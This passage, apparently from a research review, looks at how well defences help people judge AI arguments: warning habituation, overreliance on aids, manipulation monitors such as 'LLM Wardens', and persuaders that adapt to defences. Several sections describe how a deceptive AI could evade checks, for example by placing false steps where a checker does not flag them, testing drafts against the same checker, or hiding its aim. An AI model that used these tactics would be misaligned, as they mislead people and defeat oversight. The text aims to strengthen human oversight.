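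The conversations raised accuracy on the items discussed by about 21 percentage points, but they don't seem to have taught people to spot fakes. At the start of the last session, before using the chatbot, participants were 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the first (95% confidence interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher). On new items after the conversations, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. They recognised real items about as well as before but missed many more fakes, so they had become worse at telling the two apart.

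It isn't clear that the chatbot caused this decline. Nobody did the same task for a month without AI, so boredom or harder fakes in later sessions could also explain it. Accuracy fell less at the start of sessions than at the end, which suggests that people partly recovered between sessions. The experiment is better evidence that a month of correct answers doesn't improve people's skill than that it makes their skill worse.

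Participants were poor judges of what they had learned. Eighteen of the 67 became more confident in the chatbot as a teacher over the month. One of them complained in the first session that the chatbot didn't cite its sources, but said in the last session that it had taught them to compare many credible sources.

Relying on the chatbot was reasonable here, since the researchers had removed in advance every item it got wrong. But reliance can grow whether or not an AI is reliable. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people increasingly overrelied on an AI that recommended decisions, during both brief and longer use. Rani and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors who had used AI to detect cancer became worse at detecting it on their own.

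An aid can teach people to make better decisions on their own if it is designed to. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. For the bat-and-ball puzzle, the AI might explain that 10 cents is tempting because $1.10 minus $1 is 10 cents, but that the bat would then cost only 90 cents more than the ball. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved independent decisions more than ordinary explanations did, without making decisions less accurate. However, this method depends on the AI being correct, since a deceptive AI could describe the judge's correct reasoning as a common mistake.

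### Warnings that people stop noticing

A defence can also stop working while it is still on the screen, through habituation: people respond less to something they encounter repeatedly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that.

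In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tracked how people responded to security warnings in daily life for three weeks. Each weekday, 102 people chose and installed three phone apps. A notice before each installation listed what the app would be allowed to do, and about a third of the notices included something risky. At first, people refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55% among people who always saw the same design and to 76% among those who saw a design that kept changing, sometimes with animation.

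A break of a day or more also partly restored people's caution, but neither breaks nor new designs stopped the decline. The statistical model implies that refusals fell to 55% after about 70 notices with the fixed design. If the trend continued, they would reach that level after about 175 notices with the changing design.

None of the apps did any harm, so people may have learned that they could safely ignore the notices. Vance and colleagues point out that this was true of both designs, so it doesn't explain why people heeded the changing one more. Still, how to improve flags on AI arguments depends on why people ignore them. A new colour can help if people no longer notice the flags, but if they ignore them because most have been false, the checker has to become more accurate.

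Users may get used to AI Watchdog's barking dog and start ignoring it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a dog partly because people learn to overlook banners and dismiss dialog boxes, but they made it react the same way every time so that users would recognise the signal. Each bark comes with a question about the specific message, which might keep people's attention for longer.

De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that prompts to reflect can wear off in the same way. Someone who must name an assumption before accepting each answer may soon repeat a few stock assumptions. De Jong also worries that people who reflect only when software tells them to may never form the habit, and would stop reflecting if the software changed.

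### Defences without a delayed test

The trials of question formats, cognitive forcing and live chat warnings described earlier did not test whether people were still better at judging arguments days or weeks later. The Stanford experiments on Socratic dialogue included a follow-up after a month, but it measured political opinions, not accuracy. The DISARM experiment took place in a single session, and AI Watchdog's participants did their two tasks one after the other.

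A delayed test of these defences would have to check whether people judge better after the defence is gone, as they might if answering first had become a habit. It would also have to check, separately, whether the defence still works after weeks of use. Just as a checklist is useful to a pilot who can't recite it, a forcing procedure could be valuable even if people judge no better once it is gone.

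### Reviewers who use the same aid every day

Someone who grades AI answers for a living may have the aid available for every answer. For that person, it matters more that the aid keeps working after a thousand answers than that it teaches a lasting skill.

A warning could quickly lose its effect with daily use. The browser extension that Elangovan and colleagues tested flagged 44% of chatbot replies. A reviewer who read 50 replies a day would see 22 warnings a day and pass 70 on the fourth day. The notices about apps took three weeks to reach 70. Habituation may depend on more than the number of warnings, but the reviewer would also have less time to recover between them.

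The loss could be large. Suppose a checker flags 80% of the errors in a set of arguments, and the reviewer recognises half of the flagged errors they examine. If the reviewer's attention to flags fell from 87% to 55%, as it did for the app notices, the share of errors found through flags would fall from about 35% to 22%. If the flags kept changing in appearance, it would fall only to about 30%.

Dependence on an aid can do harm even when the aid is always available. In this example, a reviewer who has stopped reading unflagged passages will miss the one-fifth of errors that the checker doesn't flag, and a deceptive AI would have strong reason to put its false step in an unflagged passage.

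Working conditions can make both problems worse. De Jong notes that procedures meant to slow people down are hard to keep in workplaces that measure speed or output. For example, a reviewer paid per answer has a reason to type anything into a required text box.

Daily work could also maintain a skill, but only if reviewers learn which of their judgments were wrong. An employer could add some sound and unsound answers that experts have already checked to the reviewers' work, switch the aid off for a few of these answers, and tell reviewers afterwards how they did. Comparing monthly results would show whether the aid was losing its effect and whether reviewers were getting worse without it. The feedback might also work as a booster, as the repeated test seems to have done in the video experiment.

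## Persuaders that adapt to the defence

Judges can get used to a warning even if the AI's arguments never change. A persuader that knows about the warning, whether a person instructing an AI or an AI choosing its own approach, can also adapt its arguments. Nearly all the experiments described so far prevented this by using the same headlines, planted errors or chatbot instructions whether or not the judge had a defence.

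Let A(d, p) be the share of false arguments that judges accept when they have defence d and face persuader p. An ordinary trial keeps p the same and compares acceptance with and without d. But a deceiver can choose p after finding out what d is, so what matters is the highest acceptance that any available persuader can achieve:

A*(d) = max over p of A(d, p)

Suppose a lesson teaches people to notice when an argument relies on an expert from the wrong field. A persuader has two ways to argue for the same falsehood:

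| Argument | Acceptance without the lesson | Acceptance with the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes an irrelevant expert | 60% | 40% |
| States a false figure in plain language | 55% | 55% |

The lasting value of a defence depends on how much a persuader loses by avoiding it. Without the lesson, the persuader does best by quoting the expert. In a trial that always uses this argument, the lesson cuts acceptance from 60% to 40%. If the persuader then switches to the false figure, acceptance rises to 55%, leaving only a quarter of the 20-point reduction. The lesson still works on the argument it covers, but the persuader has another that is nearly as good.

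Any drop in people's acceptance of sound arguments remains after the persuader adapts. If the lesson also lowers that acceptance from 80% to 75%, d' rises from 0.59 to 0.93 in the trial but falls to 0.55 after the switch. People would then be slightly worse at telling sound arguments from false ones than without the lesson.

A persuader can adapt to a defence that nobody has described to it. If developers train a model on which of its arguments reviewers accept, and the reviewers all use the same checker, the training will favour arguments that the checker misses, even if nobody intends this. A persuader could also respond to how a person reacts during a conversation. *Sensed but Not Told* examines a system that adapts its messages to a person's physiological signals without telling them. Such a system could respond to the unease that a warning causes without any information about the warning.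 Telling people about the sensing might not help much, because they still wouldn't know which messages the system had changed.

### Turning people against the defence

A persuader can also attack the defence directly. Banas and Miller tested this in 2013 with 312 participants, using a film that claims the US government carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. Before watching a 40-minute clip, some participants read a page of text that inoculated them against the film, either by correcting its factual errors or by explaining its faulty logic.

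Some participants had first read another message, which Banas and Miller called metainoculation. According to *Inoculation Theory Quick Look* (Kitsch, Cooley and colleagues, 2020), this message explained how inoculation works and asked people to consider both sides and think for themselves. It didn't dispute anything in the inoculation text.

O’Mahony, Brassil and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, give these effects, in standard deviations:

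| | Fact-based inoculation | Logic-based inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation alone | 1.31 | 0.91 |
| With metainoculation first | 0.58 | 0.58 |

O'Mahony and colleagues don't explain which groups the 0.58 compares. If it measures the protection that remained, the fact-based text lost 56% of its effect and the logic-based text lost 36%. If it measures the protection that metainoculation removed, the losses were 44% and 64%. Either way, one short message removed between about a third and two thirds of the protection. They also write that the remaining effect was negligible, but neither interpretation of their figures supports that.

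The message is hard to guard against because it sounds like good advice, and sometimes it is. Banas and Miller wanted to help doctors and officials reach people whom disreputable sources had inoculated against the truth. A deceptive AI could make a similarly reasonable point about a warning system, for example that it often raises false alarms. This would probably have been true of AI Watchdog.

The experiment only partly tests adaptation. Everyone saw the same film, so the persuader's arguments didn't change. People also read the metainoculation message before the inoculation, and a persuader who arrived after the inoculation might do less damage. The result also needs replication. In *Assessing inoculation’s effectiveness in motivating resistance to conspiracy propaganda*, Bessarabova, Banas and colleagues (2024) used the same inoculation material with 319 students in the United States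 and Finland. The inoculation worked in both countries, but they did not test metainoculation.

In their study, inoculation made the students more motivated to defend their views, which accounted for part of their resistance to the film. A metainoculation message that makes the inoculation itself look like an attempt at manipulation might therefore work by making people wary of the lesson and less motivated to resist the film.

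### Making a model more persuasive

Developers can make a model much more persuasive without knowing anything about the judge's defences. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 people. Additional training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and different instructions by as much as 27%. Both mattered more than tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model.

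Suppose a model normally moves people's opinions by 10 points, and a warning halves this to 5. If training makes the model 50% more persuasive, it will move people by 15 points without the warning and 7.5 with it. The warning still halves the effect, so the model hasn't adapted to it, but the model now moves people who see the warning more than it did in the original trial. A model that also adapted to the warning could move them even further.

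The extra persuasiveness came from the models' ability to find information quickly and use it strategically. The training and instructions that made a model more persuasive also made its claims less accurate, which gives a fact-checker more errors to find but also more work. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims, about six per participant. At five minutes per claim, a judge would need half an hour to check one conversation.

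Developers can also reuse what earlier experiments found. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI used the strategy of providing information, which previous research had identified as the most effective. In one of the studies, it discussed British policies with people for a median of 14 minutes. It was more persuasive than expert humans, even though the experts could prepare in advance and earn large bonuses for changing minds.

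Changing only the wording of an argument can also help a persuader. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) used language models to add emotional language to fallacious arguments while keeping the same premises and conclusions. In a study using 1,000 arguments, the emotional framing made people worse at detecting fallacies. A persuader might therefore get the same bad inference past someone who has studied fallacies by making the wording more emotional.

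Judges could counter this by having separate software restate each argument in neutral language before they read it. The restatement would keep the faulty logic and remove the emotional framing. But it could introduce errors, so judges would need to see the original as well.

### Tests with an AI attacker

No published experiment seems to have optimised an AI to persuade people who had been warned or trained, and then measured how much of their protection remained. Two experiments from 2026 come close.

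Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, gave the same information about persuasion to an attacker and its targets. They used a language model to identify the tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims, most of them false or misleading, and sorted the tactics into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority and fear. They then wrote a briefing that explained how common the tactics are and which tend to appear together. It included a reminder that a persuasive tactic doesn't prove a claim false.

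The briefing had a modest effect on the 749 Americans tested. It did not significantly improve their ability to tell true claims from false ones overall, but on unfamiliar claims it widened the gap between their ratings of the two by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80). Belief in true claims stayed the same.

For the attack, Guo and colleagues had a language model write 2,000 false claims, some using the same information about tactics. They showed the claims only to another language model, which answered as 100 simulated Americans, because they thought it inappropriate to show people so many deliberately persuasive falsehoods. Giving the writing model the information about tactics raised the claims' average believability from 2.68 to 2.94. When the simulated judges were given the briefing, the average for the most persuasive claims fell to 2.36.

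The defence's apparent success came against an attacker using the tactics that the briefing had taught the judges to recognise. An adaptive attacker would avoid those tactics. The briefing also lowered the believability of the most persuasive claims by 0.58 points, about the same as the average drop of 0.60 for all 2,000 claims. An attacker who knew the tactics therefore probably still had an advantage over one who didn't, even against briefed judges.

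The briefing might even help an attacker who writes plainly. In a separate test, it raised the simulated judges' belief in true claims from 4.03 to 4.69. Those claims came from news outlets and official sources, and the judges may have believed them more because of their plain style. If so, the briefing could also make false claims written in that style more believable. This may not happen with people, since the human participants did not believe true claims more after the briefing. But nobody has tested it with plainly written false claims.

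In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a live defence on 120 people. Participants made four decisions with help from a chatbot: whom to hire, which business strategy to present, which fund to invest in, and how much access to give a coding assistant. In two of the four, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. For about half of the participants, a second model, the warden, read the conversation and sent them private advice when it detected possible manipulation.

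| | No warden | With warden |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative chatbot achieved its goal | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| Change in good decisions with an honest chatbot | – | −8.6 points |

Unlike the trials of DISARM and AI Watchdog, this one included an honest chatbot, so it shows how much harm the warnings do when a chatbot is honest. At these rates, the warden prevents more bad decisions than it causes if more than about a fifth of the chatbots are manipulative. If an adaptive chatbot regained three quarters of its lost influence, as in the first example, that threshold would rise to about half.

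The warden was a weaker model than the chatbot it watched. In simulations with 14 kinds of decision, even a warden no more capable than the simulated person it protected cut the manipulator's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%. A warden as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. This is encouraging for people who need to supervise AI systems with weaker models. But the manipulator never saw the warden's advice, so it could respond only to its target's replies.

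An adaptive manipulator might succeed in cases like the hiring decision. There the warden reduced manipulation by 19 points, which was not statistically significant, compared with 38 to 45 points for the other three decisions. It also often misclassified honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. When manipulation resembles ordinary advice, a more sensitive warden would catch more of it but also produce more false alarms.

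### What each defence forces a persuader to avoid

How easily a persuader can get around a defence depends on what the defence relies on. The last column below is a rough judgment, since nobody has measured these losses directly.

| The defence relies on | Examples | To avoid it, the persuader must | Likely loss for the persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named tactic | Technique lessons, AI Watchdog | Use another tactic or write plainly | Moderate |
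| An invalid step | Fallacy lessons and flags | Put the falsehood in a premise | Little or none |
| A visible hidden aim | DISARM, disclosed instructions | Keep the aim out of anything people can inspect | Depends on who makes the disclosure |
| A cheap check against the world | Calculations, source searches | Choose a falsehood that is hard to check | Large for simple facts, small for specialised ones |

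Avoiding a named tactic can make a persuader less effective. In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot gained influence by openly promoting sponsored books instead of only listing them first. It lost about 60% of that gain when it hid its intent. Technique-based inoculation could have lasting value if avoiding the tactics it teaches weakens persuaders similarly. But the chatbot was avoiding detection in general, and it might lose much less if it had to avoid only three or four tactics from a lesson.

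Invalid steps are easier to avoid. Any invalid argument becomes valid if the writer adds a premise that connects the reasons to the conclusion. For example, the bus-tour explanation would be valid if it also said that the tour opened with "Abort-a-Palooza" on April 2. A reader or program looking only for bad inferences would then find nothing wrong, and someone would have to look up the tour dates to catch the error. Adding the premise might also make the argument more persuasive, since Danry and colleagues found that people believed false headlines more when the deceptive explanation was valid.

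A persuader can hide its aim more easily when the information about that aim comes from the persuader itself. DISARM took its labels from the chatbot's own plans, which an adaptive chatbot could write to mislead. An independent auditor who publishes the chatbot's instructions is harder to fool. But if a model acquired its aim in training, the instructions may not include it.

A general warning that a chatbot may be one-sided doesn't require anyone to discover its aim. In one of their experiments, Orchinik and Rand randomly assigned the chatbot to use either facts or emotional appeals. The warning's effect did not vary significantly between the two strategies or across political topics. This suggests a persuader couldn't avoid the warning's effect just by switching between facts and emotion. However, the researchers chose both strategies in advance, and nothing suggests the chatbot knew about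 the warning. A persuader that did know might try to seem balanced, for example by including a few weak arguments for the other side.

Checks against the world are the hardest defence to get around with clever wording. In the maze experiments, no explanation could change the fact that a wrong route went through a wall. A persuader who expects such checks has to find a falsehood that the checks won't reveal. This is difficult if the question is when a bridge opened, but much easier if the answer depends on unpublished measurements or on one test result in a long medical record. Checks therefore give judges less protection on questions like the last two, where they need more help.

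People can also miss false steps when a deceptive AI influences what they check. The AI can use leading questions to direct attention to sound steps, and it can exploit a checker that shares its errors. In the earlier bridge example, checking the six or so steps that software flagged would reveal 40% of false steps. If a deceiver could test drafts on the same software and submit only one whose false step the software missed, those checks would reveal none.

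Random checks don't have this weakness. If the engineer checks 12 of the 60 steps at random, the chance of finding the error is 10% wherever the deceiver puts it. That is much lower than 40%, and the deceiver could still reduce it by making the false step harder to recognise. An engineer could also combine the two methods by checking the flagged steps and a few others at random.

Cognitive forcing relies on the judge's own knowledge. Once judges have written down an answer, a persuader can't influence how they arrived at it, but an AI that sees the answer can tailor its argument to that judge. An interface could prevent this by hiding the first answer from the AI, but that wouldn't help judges who couldn't make a reasonable attempt at the problem.

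### Combining defences

A persuader may be able to avoid one defence only by running into another. Suppose people accept 55% of false arguments without help. Fallacy flags reduce this to 35% for arguments with an invalid step but do nothing about false premises. Source checks reduce it to 35% for arguments with a false premise but do nothing about invalid steps. The persuader can use either kind of argument:

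| Judge's defence | Acceptance if the persuader adapts |
|---|---|
| Fallacy flags, and the persuader knows it | 55% |
| Source checks, and the persuader knows it | 55% |
| One of the two, with equal chance, and the persuader doesn't know which | 45% |
| Both | 35% |

Neither defence works alone against a persuader that knows about it, but together they reduce acceptance by 20 points. The third row shows that secrecy can help too. It may not last, because a persuader could work out which defence a judge has from the arguments the judge rejects, or a company might publish the details of its checker.

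Using both defences takes more time and, like adding a second checker, could make people reject more sound arguments. An employer would have to decide whether the protection is worth these drawbacks.

### A trial with an adaptive persuader

To find out how much protection survives, researchers would have to let an AI improve against people who have the defence. They could start with one model and make two versions of it. They would tune one on judges without a defence and the other, with equal effort, on judges with a lesson. Then they would test both versions on both kinds of judge. The acceptance of false arguments might look like this:

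| | Persuader tuned on judges without the lesson | Persuader tuned on judges with the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Judges without the lesson | 66% | 62% |
| Judges with the lesson | 44% | 58% |

An ordinary trial would use only the first column and find a 22-point benefit. Against the better persuader for each kind of judge, acceptance is 66% without the lesson and 58% with it, so the real benefit is 8 points. Without the first version, researchers couldn't tell whether the second had adapted to the lesson or had become more persuasive in general, as the models tested by Hackenburg and colleagues did.

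The final test would need new judges and new questions. If researchers tried 20 versions of a persuader and reported the highest acceptance rate among the judges they tuned it on, part of that rate would be luck. They should also report how much tuning they did, since a defence that works against a persuader after ten rounds of tuning might fail after a thousand.

The judges would also need to see honest arguments for true conclusions, as in any trial of a defence. The same trial could compare several defences, including a general warning, independent source checks and both together.

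Such a trial would have to be much larger than most of those so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 22-point difference, researchers need about 75 independent judgments per group, compared with about 575 for an eight-point difference. They would need additional people for the tuning, although simulated judges could help to rule out weak versions. Wachowiak and colleagues found that no single language model predicted people's decisions well. Averaging several models did better, but many differences remained, so the final test has to use people.

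Researchers could limit the risks by using puzzles or harmless factual questions, and by giving everyone the correct answers afterwards. They should also keep the tuned persuader private. Guo and colleagues took a similar precaution by sharing their prompts and false claims only on request.

A second trial could then use long technical arguments and expert judges. It would need problems that experts find hard to check but whose answers the researchers know, such as old engineering designs with flaws that were found only after construction. The experts would have to be unfamiliar with those designs, and the AI could argue that both the flawed designs and similar ones that proved sound were safe.
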